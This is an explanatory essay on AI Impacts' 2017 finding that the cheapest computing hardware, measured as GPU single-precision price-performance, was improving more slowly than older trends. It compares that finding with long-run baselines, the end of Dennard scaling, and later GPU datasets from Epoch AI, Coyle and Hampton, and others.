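# AI Impacts' 2017 finding that computing was getting cheaper more slowly

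## The price of computing and why AI forecasters track it

In November 2017, the research group AI Impacts (2017) reported that the price of the cheapest computing hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. When Katja Grace (2017) announced the result, she put the new figure at about twelve years and called the finding tentative. She and Paul Christiano had founded AI Impacts in 2014 to research questions about the future of AI, and the group was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California.

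The rate at which computing gets cheaper matters because many forecasters have predicted when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when enough computing would become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argued that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He compared the retina's edge and motion detection with similar computer vision programs, and concluded that the retina does the work of 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is 100,000 times larger, so he estimated its equivalent at perhaps 100 million MIPS. Extending past trends, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would offer that much in the 2020s. Such a date depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Hardware that is a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in 12 years if prices fell tenfold every four years, but in 36 years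 if they fell tenfold every twelve. Moravec lengthened his own forecast in 2009, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990, though AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* mentions no evidence of such a slowing. Grace wrote that forecasters commonly assume the old rate, and that anyone can check whether it still holds.

### Units and conversions

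A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOPS is how many a machine does per second. A gigaFLOPS is a billion FLOPS. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, normally in FLOPS per dollar. The 2017 finding concerns the cheapest hardware available at a given date, as measured by price-performance, rather than the average product on sale.

Two chips with the same FLOPS figure can run at different speeds. One reason is precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number: 64 in double precision (FP64), 32 in single precision (FP32) and 16 in half precision (FP16). Fewer bits allow faster calculation, so one chip has several FLOPS figures, and a trend is meaningful only if the precision stays fixed. AI Impacts used single precision. The other reason is that most published figures are theoretical peaks, which are calculated from the chip's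 specifications and are higher than the speeds reached in use.

The type of chip also matters, because the 2017 finding is about GPUs (graphics processing units) and most of the older record is about CPUs (central processing units). A CPU is the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, while a GPU does many calculations in parallel. Makers designed GPUs to render video, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates their growing use in machine learning to around 2010.

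Authors report the speed of a trend in different ways. The tenfold time is the number of years that price-performance takes to rise tenfold. Since 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10, the conversions are:

tenfold time = doubling time × 3.32

annual growth = 10^(1/tenfold time) − 1

If computing per dollar grows tenfold every four years, it doubles every 1.2 years and grows 78% a year. If it takes twelve years to grow tenfold, it doubles every 3.6 years and grows 21% a year. Over twelve years, the faster trend multiplies computing per dollar by 1,000 and the slower one by 10.

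Economists often report logarithmic rates, which look smaller than ordinary growth rates. William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used natural logarithms, and Coyle and Hampton used logarithms to base 10. A tenfold gain every four years is ordinary growth of about 78% a year, but it would appear as about 58% in his tables and 25% in theirs. A reader who took all three percentages for ordinary growth rates would wrongly conclude that growth had slowed.

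### Moore's law and the price of performance

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 65,000 components per chip in 1975, a doubling every year. Later versions of the law are slower. Coyle and Hampton give a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, which means the number grows tenfold in 5 to 6.6 years.

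The price-performance version of Moore's law holds that computing per dollar grows exponentially over the long run. Nordhaus dates the rapid fall in computing costs to the mid-1940s, before the chip, when computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes. By his measure, computer performance grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law itself would indicate.

After about 2004, the gap reversed. Until then, a chip's power consumption had depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, so makers could double the transistor count without using more power. When that relationship broke down, limits on power and heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) that transistor counts still kept growing because makers put several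 processor cores on each chip. Transistor counts are therefore a poor substitute for prices and measured speeds in forecasting when a given amount of computing will become affordable.

### The long-run estimates

Recent data alone can show that computing was getting cheaper at a low rate in the years up to 2017. Showing that the rate had fallen also requires a trustworthy earlier rate in comparable units, and dating the change to around 2008 requires a record that runs through that year using a consistent method. AI Impacts took its earlier rate from four existing efforts, which its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares.

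The oldest of these estimates is from Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), which found that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Nordhaus measured power in millions of standard operations per second (MSOPS), using a weighted mix of additions and multiplications, and treated one MSOPS as roughly equal to one MIPS.

In the 2007 version, which was not among the four, Nordhaus covered 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. No single test fits all of them, so he chained several together: time to add for the early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory for the mainframes, and modern benchmark programs for the rest. Large errors could build up over such a long chain, so he checked it by timing a then-current computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this measure, the computer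 was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in his chained index, a close match over eleven orders of magnitude.

MIPS is the number of machine instructions, in millions, that a processor carries out each second. The work done by one instruction varies between processors and may not involve fractional numbers, so MIPS and FLOPS can grow at different rates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured both in their 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain in software. They used a large collection of CPU prices and speeds, and for FLOPS they used Linpack, a standard test of numerical calculation. AI Impacts reports that they found MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOPS per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2).

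Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series for MIPS per dollar to 2014, using CPU data from hardware websites. They judged the trend "still exponential" but gave no rate. AI Impacts estimated the figures of four and five years from their data. The last of the four sources is a Wikipedia table of the cheapest way to assemble one gigaFLOPS of computing power at various dates.

| Estimate | Measure, per dollar | Period | Tenfold time, whole period | Tenfold time, latest part |
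|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | MSOPS | 1940–2001 | about 5 years | about 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Chained benchmarks | 1945–2006 | 6.2 years (to 1980) | 3.6 years (after 1980) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | MIPS | 1940s to about 2002 | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOPS | 1940s to about 2002 | 7.7 years | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | MIPS | 1940–2014 | about 5 years | about 4 years (from 2000) |
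| Wikipedia table | FLOPS | 1961–2015 | 3.9 years | about 3 years (from 1997) |

### What lies behind the four-year figure

AI Impacts' 2017 baselines were a tenfold fall in the price of computing every four years over the past 25 years and every eight years over the past 75. The two baselines are also based on different measures of computing. The eight-year figure is Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years for FLOPS. AI Impacts described the four-year figure as a trend in FLOPS per dollar too, but its 2015 comparison only weakly supports that description. Of the four recent estimates behind the figure, two are in MIPS and one is in MSOPS. The only one in FLOPS is the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts called "dubious". The table had few citations and only two entries from before 1990, and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find on the market.

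The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the baseline. If computing per dollar takes 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold, it grows 15% to 26% a year. That is down from 78% if the baseline is tenfold growth every four years, but from only 35% if it is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for FLOPS. The upper end of their confidence interval, 9.2 years, is close to the 10-year lower end of the 2017 range.

Still, the eight-year figure is probably too slow for the 1990s. It averages over several decades, and Sandberg and Bostrom found that growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s before it sped up. They also estimated that FLOPS grows as MIPS to the power of 0.89. If machine prices hold steady, a tenfold gain every four years in MIPS then corresponds to one about every 4.5 years in FLOPS, so the change of units can account for only a small part of the gap between four years and twelve.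 The baseline lacks a good FLOPS series that shows this directly. The four estimates are also less independent than they look, since both Nordhaus's early series and the one that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended draw on data that Moravec had collected.

Computing may also not have improved at a constant rate in the past. In a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long series from Koh and Magee's data, including one for speed of computation, and rejected steady exponential growth in every case. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates imply that the price of computing took 5 to 6 years to fall by a factor of ten between 1945 and 1975, almost 11 years in the decade from 1975, and 3 years in the decade from 1985. He could not settle when the slowdown happened or what caused it. Computing had therefore probably already gone through one decade at the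 pace AI Impacts reported in 2017, and the fastest decade on record followed it.

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the prices of CPU chips instead of whole computers. Averaged over four benchmarks, their rates imply that the price of computing would fall tenfold in about 5 years at the 2000–2005 rate and 11 years at the 2005–2015 rate. The average for 2015–2022 implies about 70 years, but it is distorted by one benchmark on which computing became more expensive. The two benchmarks on which chips with many cores score higher imply 20 to 24 years. Coyle and Hampton's regressions for CPUs show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that the slowdown came in the mid-2010s "but not earlier".

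If those regressions are right, the kind of machine behind the four-year baseline had slowed to a tenfold improvement every eleven years well before 2017, and an average over the 25 years to 2015 mixes a fast period with a slow one. This supports the claim that the rate fell, but it is weaker evidence of when, because Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 as a breakpoint on the basis that Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, rather than estimating the year from the data. The MIPS series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended conflicts with theirs. It averages a tenfold improvement every four years through 2014, although AI Impacts noticed that it seemed to decline sharply in its last few years.

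The price levels are also inconsistent. Grace remarked that hardware in 2017 looked much cheaper than some past trends would predict and more expensive than others would. She suspected bad conversions between measures, but allowed that there might have been a burst of faster growth missing from both the old and new records. A one-off move from CPUs to much cheaper GPUs would produce such a jump between the two datasets.

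## How AI Impacts measured the trend in 2017

AI Impacts published *2017 trend in the cost of computing* on 11 November 2017, and Grace's companion post, *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, followed two weeks later. The researchers wanted to know whether prices had kept to their long-run trend over the previous few years. Answering that requires much better data than measuring the long-run trend does.

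Suppose computing gets ten times cheaper every eight years. Over 75 years, computing per dollar grows by more than nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so if one end of the record is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated time for a tenfold gain is still between seven and nine years. Over five years, the same error is larger than the difference between a tenfold gain every four years, which multiplies computing per dollar by 18, and a tenfold gain every twelve years, which multiplies it by 2.6. Grace suspected that long-run charts look orderly even when each point is accurate only to within three orders of magnitude, because the trend spans ten or fifteen.

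AI Impacts looked for large, consistent sets of recent prices and speeds, preferably speeds measured with Linpack or a similar test. The researchers found that machines had been tested on different benchmarks, and that some FLOPS figures came with no explanation. In two cases, a benchmark with the same name gave substantially different results at different times, apparently because its makers had updated it. Prices varied by seller and date, and for many machines the researchers couldn't find a release price (the maker's recommended price at launch).

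### Why GPUs, and why single precision

AI Impacts compared several kinds of hardware and kept only GPUs, because the question was about the cheapest hardware. The leading supercomputers cost about $3 per gigaFLOPS, Google's tensor processing units (chips specialised for machine learning) about $0.95, and the cheapest of a few popular CPUs $0.71, though results differed by a factor of five between versions of the CPU benchmark. In 2015, cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other forms. The hourly price of one rented server fell from $1.17 to $0.62 between April 2015 and October 2017, a pace that would cut the price tenfold in about nine years. AI Impacts set this trend aside because hardware may have only a small influence on what cloud companies charge.

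Using GPUs suits the question, but a GPU-only series leaves out the one-time price cut that buyers got by switching from CPUs.

The choice of single precision greatly affected the result. AI Impacts also collected double-precision speeds for the same chips, and by that measure price-performance had made no progress in five years and had become markedly worse. The researchers guessed that makers were giving up double-precision speed to gain single-precision speed, since many of the chips either lacked double precision or ran it up to 32 times slower. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) supports that guess. Among the 1,929 GPUs it covers, those designed for gaming usually have 32 single-precision units for every double-precision unit, while those designed for scientific computing usually have two. Using double-precision speeds would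 therefore have made a change in what makers were building look like a stall in the technology.

FP32 is a limited measure for the same reason. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia added hardware for half precision in 2016 and tensor cores, which do only the matrix arithmetic that neural networks depend on, in 2017. A series fixed at FP32 compares the same kind of computation over time, but it misses the gains from this hardware. Those gains were too new in November 2017 to have much effect on a trend measured over eight or ten years, but they matter more if the trend is extended into the 2020s.

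### Theoretical peak performance from Wikipedia

For its main dataset, AI Impacts took speeds and prices from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and of Intel's Xeon Phi processors, and filled some gaps from other sources. The researchers believed that the speeds were theoretical peaks and the prices were release prices, but they had checked only a few of the prices and had not thoroughly reviewed Wikipedia's calculations. They dropped every chip that had no listed price. This probably biases the sample towards consumer cards, because makers often publish no price for data-centre chips, a problem Del Sozzo and colleagues also had years later. The bias is fairly harmless when looking for the cheapest hardware, since consumer cards usually offer more FP32 speed per dollar.

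The researchers did not fit a curve to these data. They read the rate off the chart, and judged that the best price-performance had grown by somewhere between half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten:

8 years ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude = 16 years per tenfold gain

10 years ÷ 1 order of magnitude = 10 years per tenfold gain

The published range of 10 to 16 years therefore comes from two readings of one chart and is not a confidence interval.

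Taken literally, the two readings imply that computing per dollar rose tenfold from 2007 to 2017 but only 3.2-fold from 2009 to 2017, so it grew by about the same factor in the first two years as in the next eight. Growth in those first two years would then match the old rate of a tenfold gain every four years. AI Impacts did not draw this inference, and the two figures are probably too rough to support it. The researchers offered them as the limits of a single estimate and saw no particular slowing in the chart. Still, the calculation shows how much the estimated rate depends on the starting year.

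The end date matters too, because the best available value improves in jumps. When the researchers wrote, nothing had beaten the most cost-effective chip for almost a year, which was normal for the series. Ending the measurement at that chip's release would shorten the 16-year figure to about 14 years and the 10-year figure to about 9.

The investigation also relied on AI Impacts' impression that theoretical peak speeds exceed real speeds by a roughly constant factor, in which case the trend is the same for both. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the ratio of peak FP32 speed to memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory) grew by about 22% a year in the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, because a chip that has to wait for data cannot reach its peak speed. Much of that growth came after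 Nvidia extended tensor cores to 32-bit work in 2020, so it is weaker evidence about the years before 2017. But if consumer cards had the same problem, their useful price-performance improved even more slowly than the Wikipedia data suggest.

### Archived PassMark pages

The other dataset uses measured speeds and retailers' asking prices. It comes from PassMark, a company that collects results from people who run its benchmark software. According to PassMark's *Price Performance* (2024), the company's value chart at that time divided each card's score on G3D Mark, its graphics test, by the lowest price among its affiliated retailers. In 2017 AI Impacts could not tell where the prices came from. Coyle and Hampton, who used PassMark's CPU prices, thought those were scraped from Amazon and eBay.

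AI Impacts built a history from archive.org copies of PassMark's page of best-value GPUs. Each copy lists active prices, meaning what a card cost on the day of the copy, possibly years after its launch. A card built in 2010 could therefore appear at a discount on the 2013 page. The researchers thought it unlikely that such discounts had filled the list with old, slow cards that nobody would want for serious work, since people evidently find the list worth consulting.

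They also avoided the very top of the list, where high values appeared and then vanished. A real advance should have lasted, since hardware that was cheap in 2012 should still have been cheap in 2013. They used the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead, which is roughly the third-best card on each list. This series followed an exponential curve closely, with a doubling time of 3.7 years:

3.7 years × 3.32 = 12.3 years per tenfold gain

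The data run from about 2011 to early 2017. A quantity that doubles every 3.7 years grows only about threefold in six years, so the twelve-year figure is an extrapolation to twice the period observed.

A graphics score is also an imperfect measure of arithmetic speed. AI Impacts knew little about how PassMark calculated the score, and it found a sudden drop in PassMark's CPU data that it attributed to a change in the benchmark. A similar change in the GPU test could alter the measured trend without any change in the hardware.

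The two datasets probably contain many of the same Nvidia and AMD cards, so their agreement isn't evidence about other kinds of hardware. It is more useful for checking the measurements. The Wikipedia data combines calculated speeds with launch prices, while the PassMark data combines test scores with shop prices, so there is no reason to expect a mistake in Wikipedia's tables to appear in PassMark's.

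Both datasets share a problem that AI Impacts raised about its own way of working. When a calculation gave an unbelievable result, the researchers searched for the error behind it. They did not do this when a result was believable, so the remaining errors probably push the estimate towards what they already found plausible. They knew of no good remedy except to warn readers and invite corrections. The direction of the bias is unclear because they did not record what they expected. If they had expected the old trend to continue, the bias would have hidden some of the slowdown.

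### A low rate, and a fall from an earlier one

The larger the error needed to overturn the result, the less these weaknesses matter. The table compares the growth in each series with the growth expected from the two older baselines over the same number of years.

| Series | Length | Growth found | Growth at tenfold every 4 years | Growth at tenfold every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, slower reading | 8 years | 3.2-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |
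| Wikipedia, faster reading | 10 years | 10-fold | 316-fold | 18-fold |
| PassMark, fitted trend | about 6 years | 3.1-fold | 32-fold | 5.6-fold |

If GPUs had kept up the four-year pace, the Wikipedia data would have to understate their progress by a factor of about 32 and the PassMark data by a factor of about 10. It is hard to believe that two datasets built differently would both have such large errors in the same direction. So the evidence that the rate was low in the years measured is good, despite the flaws in the data. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, a later analysis of 470 GPUs, found that price performance for the top GPUs took just under ten years to improve tenfold.

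The evidence that the rate had fallen is weaker. Against the eight-year baseline, the shortfall is only a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, which ordinary errors in prices and benchmarks could produce. The four-year baseline implies a large slowdown, but it rests mostly on MIPS and on CPUs, so comparing it with the 2017 figures changes both the measure and the type of machine at the same point in the record. Another rough figure is closer to the eight-year baseline. A computer architect interviewed in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser, 2013) put the price of one MIPS at about $5,000 in 1971 and 4 cents in 2013, a tenfold fall about every eight years.

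AI Impacts acknowledged that the change of measures might explain the difference in rates. Grace thought it probably did not, but she reported no test of this. GPUs are little use for testing it, because Nvidia's first data-centre GPUs came out only in the mid-2000s, so there is almost no earlier trend to compare with.

Grace often found that computing in 2017 was cheaper than the old trends predicted, even though its price was falling more slowly. A forecaster who took her results at face value would often have had to lower the starting price as well as slow its future fall. The lower starting price would bring forward the date of affordable hardware, while the slower fall would delay it.

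### Dennard scaling and the 2008 date

The year 2008 comes from later use of the 2017 finding, which doesn't mention it. Notably, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra treated 2008 to 2018 as a slow decade. In its overview of long-run trends, AI Impacts placed the slower rate in the "past 6-8 years", meaning it began between 2009 and 2011 if counted back from 2017, and dated the underlying data to about 2011 to 2017. Because these data fall almost entirely within the slow period, they can't show when it began. Both datasets also looked steady throughout, with no visible break.

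The usual case for a break rests on physics, and specifically on the end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s. Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974 what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching depends on its capacitance C (how much charge it must move), the voltage V and the clock frequency f:

power ∝ C × V² × f

When every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 times its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times their former values, while frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and uses no more power. If the chip costs about the same to make, each generation greatly increases computing per dollar.

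The scheme depends on lowering the voltage, but that stopped working. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which must fall along with the supply voltage if the chip is to stay fast. But current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) reports that supply voltages fell slowly if at all from the 130-nanometre generation of chips onwards. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) puts the turning point for fast chips at the 90-nanometre generation, where a further cut in voltage would have raised total power for the same performance. If voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, power per transistor stays the same and power per unit of area doubles with each generation,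 which cooling cannot keep up with for long.

This explains why CPU clock speeds stalled, but it affects parallel chips less directly. Two processing units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and they use less power because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. From this, Dennard and colleagues calculated that after two more generations a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, without using more power. Total throughput would rise by a factor of 5.3 if engineers could control the variation between transistors and the work could be divided among the processors.

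Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) were much less hopeful in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They modelled chips of fixed size and power, including GPU-like designs with many simple cores, and found that power limits would force designers to leave a growing share of each chip switched off. Even under the industry's own projections, parallel programs would run only 7.9 times faster after five generations, compared with 32 times if performance doubled each generation. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that this meant a 7.9-fold gain in ten years, and that 3.7-fold was more realistic. If chip prices held steady, those gains would improve price-performance tenfold every 11 to 18 years, which is close to the 2017 result.

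GPUs did not follow that projection. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak FP32 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.67 years up to 2025, or about 60-fold in a decade. Peak speed is easier to raise than the speed of real programs, and part of the gain came from chips that were more expensive and used more power. Release prices doubled about every five years and power consumption about every fifteen. Even so, the end of Dennard scaling did not stop parallel chips from getting much faster.

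It may still have slowed GPUs later than CPUs. Sun and colleagues found that GPU clock speeds tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, with the biggest jump in 2016, long after CPU clocks had stalled. The power of flagship cards rose from about 150 watts to about 300, a level they first reached around 2010 to 2012 and then rarely exceeded, because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat. Once power stops rising, speed can grow only as fast as FLOPS per watt, which doubled every three to four years. At steady card prices, that means a tenfold gain in price-performance every 10 to 13 years. By this reasoning, progress would have slowed a few years before 2008 for CPUs and a few years after 2008 for GPUs.

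## What later GPU data show

Researchers have measured the price-performance of GPUs several more times since 2017, mostly with larger datasets. Their estimates of how long it takes to improve tenfold range from 4.5 to 17 years, and much of this spread comes from measuring different things. For the cheapest hardware at single precision, the subject of the 2017 finding, the estimates are 9.8, 12.5 and 17 years. For the arithmetic that neural networks use, on hardware designed for it, they are between 4.5 and 7 years.

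In 2018 Median Group, a research organisation, compiled the first new dataset, which covered prices and speeds for 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, again examined the cheapest GPUs but used much better price data, including 38,138 active prices for 352 GPUs from PassMark. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, merged Median Group's data with those of Sun and colleagues into a dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Coyle and Hampton used Epoch's data to test whether progress slowed in 2015. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and in 2026 Epoch AI analysed the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025.

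The table lists the results from fastest to slowest. Real prices are adjusted for inflation, unlike nominal prices. Tensor cores perform only fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. The tenfold times for Coyle and Hampton, Del Sozzo and colleagues, and Epoch's 2026 analysis are calculated from the annual rates they report.

| Study | Hardware | Period | Prices | Precision | Tenfold time |
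|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | 2015–2020 | Active, real | FP16 fused multiply-add | 4.5 years |
| Median Group, 2018, before corrections | 223 GPUs | Up to 2018 | One per model | FP32 | 5.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Purchase, real | Adjusted for number of bits | 5.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | Release, nominal | FP16, with tensor cores | 6.7 years |
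| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | One per model | FP32 | 6.9 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, 2023 | Epoch's 470 GPUs | 2006–2015 | Real | FP32 | 7.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs | 2006–2021 | One per model | FP16 | 7.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | One per model | FP32 | 8.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | Release, nominal | FP32, with tensor cores | 8.5 years |
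| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best GPU each month | 2006–2021 | One per model | FP32 | 9.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | 2015–2020 | Active, real | FP16 | 10 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, 2023 | Epoch's 470 GPUs | 2015–2022 | Real | FP32 | 12.3 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | 2007–2020 | Release, real | FP32 | 12.5 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | 2011–2020 | Active, real | FP32 | 17 years |

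### The cheapest hardware at single precision

Bergal's two FP32 results differ mainly because they use different prices. For release prices, she tracked the lowest launch price per FLOPS reached by any GPU so far, which fell by about 17% a year from late 2007. It had stopped falling in 2017, at about $0.03 per gigaFLOPS. AI Impacts offered a $20 bounty to anyone who could find a cheaper card, and nobody claimed it. The lowest price had also been flat between 2009 and 2011, so the later pause didn't necessarily mean that the trend had slowed.

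For active prices, Bergal discarded the cheapest 5% of offers in every ten-day period, since some were for only one or a few cards, and took the cheapest that remained. These prices fell by about 13% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the time they take to fall tenfold is 16.3 to 18.1 years, but it reflects only the scatter around the trend, not the quality of the source, and the result depends nearly entirely on PassMark. A second dataset, from price-comparison sites, gave about 12 years, but Bergal distrusted it because it included cards on sale two years before their release. Cryptocurrency miners probably pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but this hardly affects the estimate, since the data up to the end of 2016 give 16 years.

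Starting both series in 2011 raises the release-price figure from 12.5 to 13.5 years. Discounts on old cards may explain the rest of the gap. In early 2011 the best active price was about a quarter below the best release price, because a card that had launched at $259, the Radeon HD 5850, was selling for $185. A series that starts from a discount has less far to fall:

growth in 9 years at a tenfold time of 13.5 years = 4.6-fold

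growth left after a 1.35-fold head start = 3.4-fold

tenfold time at that growth = about 17 years

This would explain all of the remaining gap if both series ended at the same level. AI Impacts preferred the 17-year figure because active prices are closer to what people pay. The release-price figure is probably a better guide to how fast the technology improved. Epoch AI later cited the study as finding 14.7 years, which is about midway between the two results.

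Epoch estimated that price-performance for the best GPU each month took 9.8 years to grow tenfold, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 11.7 years. That estimate is just below the 2017 range of 10 to 16 years and faster than either of Bergal's results. The dates probably explain part of the difference. Bergal left out a steep fall before late 2007, which she attributed to missing data, and her series ended during a pause. Epoch's data run from 2006 to 2021. A reader of Epoch's study noticed that the points before 2008 looked different from the rest, and judged by eye that price-performance afterwards took more than four years to double, or more than 13 years to grow tenfold.

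A price from 2023 offers a rough check. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that computing has followed an accelerating trend since 1900. Its latest example is AMD's RX 7600, which offered 21.4 trillion FLOPS at FP32 for $269.99, or about 1.3 cents per gigaFLOPS. The best card of 2017 cost 3 cents per gigaFLOPS, so price-performance had grown about 2.4-fold in six years, or 2.8-fold after inflation. That implies a tenfold gain every 13 to 16 years. At the old rate of a tenfold gain every four years, price-performance would have grown 32-fold. The example fits the slow rate much better than the trend it was meant to illustrate, although the difference would be hard to see on a chart covering more than a century.

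### Averages and fitted lines

Epoch AI found that the average GPU improved faster than the best ones, with a doubling time of 2.46 years across all 470 GPUs and 2.95 years for the best. The difference was statistically significant. These rates imply that the gap between the average and best cards roughly halved over fifteen years. It can't keep narrowing at this rate indefinitely, because the average can't overtake the best. The narrowing gap also makes the average a poor substitute for the cheapest hardware.

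Epoch's faster figure for GPUs used in machine learning has a similar weakness. It covers only 26 models, and the confidence interval for the time to a tenfold improvement runs from 5.1 to 10.4 years. The older models in this group were mediocre value for money and the newer ones were among the best, so laboratories may have started buying GPUs that were better value. Epoch thought this could explain the faster figure and considered 2.5 years a more reliable doubling time.

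Median Group's estimate is the hardest to establish, because doubling times of both 1.5 and 3.5 years are attributed to the group (equivalent to tenfold times of 5 and 11.6 years). Epoch's comparison of earlier work lists 1.5 years, but that figure no longer stands. According to a note in the comparison, Epoch found errors in Median Group's estimates, which the group has since corrected. The 3.5-year figure is closer to other results for the cheapest hardware, but the note doesn't give the corrected rate, so it is safer to rely on Epoch's analysis, which includes Median Group's GPUs.

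Median Group's method was also controversial. The usual way to fit an exponential trend is to take logarithms and draw the straight line that best fits the points, counting each equally, so that an error of 10% matters as much for an old card as for a new one. Median Group took logarithms but weighted each point by the square root of its value, so a card with 100 times the price-performance of another counted ten times as much. Critics said the points should count equally, since errors in this kind of data tend to grow in proportion to the values.

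Median Group replied that the points did not form a straight line even after taking logarithms. If so, the growth rate changed over the period, and no choice of weights can produce a single rate that describes all of it. Weighting recent cards more heavily moves the estimate closer to the recent rate, while equal weights give something closer to an average over the period. One critic suggested fitting two exponential trends joined at a particular date, which is essentially what Coyle and Hampton later did.

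### Whether GPUs slowed in 2015

Coyle and Hampton fitted a line to Epoch's data on 470 GPUs, allowing it to bend once, at the start of 2015. FP32 price-performance improved at a rate of tenfold every 7.0 years before the bend (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.1) and tenfold every 12.3 years after it (8.8 to 20). The change is statistically significant. Because the data cover only GPUs, this is direct evidence of a slowdown that avoids the switch from CPUs, which complicates comparisons with older trends.

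Coyle and Hampton's 2015 breakpoint is poor evidence of when the slowdown happened. They chose 2015 to space their breakpoints evenly and used no earlier one for GPUs. A trend line that can bend only in 2015 will show any slowdown as starting then, even if it began in 2008 or 2012. Growth may also have been temporarily fast at the start of the data, because makers were then turning graphics chips into general-purpose processors. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for general computing on GPUs, in 2007.

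The switch from CPUs to GPUs also affects the price of computing as a whole. Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds of chip into one index, but they lacked data on how much of each people used, so they tried different assumptions. When they assumed that the GPU share started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the time for the price to fall tenfold lengthened from 11 years in 2005–2015 to 54 years in 2015–2022. When they assumed 30% growth, which brought the share to about half, it lengthened only from 11 years to 12. So a buyer who moved to GPUs could have seen almost no slowdown after 2015, even though both kinds of chip were improving more slowly.

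The slowdown after 2015 may also partly reflect the choice of FP32. The FP16 hardware and tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2016 and 2017 take up transistors that could otherwise do FP32 work. Coyle and Hampton used FP32 because Epoch had found similar trends at both precisions, but Epoch's FP16 figures left out tensor cores.

### Lower precision and tensor cores

A researcher who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2022 study later called FP32 the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignores tensor cores and lower precisions. The researcher had come to think that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which charts FP32 speeds for AI hardware, also warns that modern training typically uses faster, lower-precision calculations.

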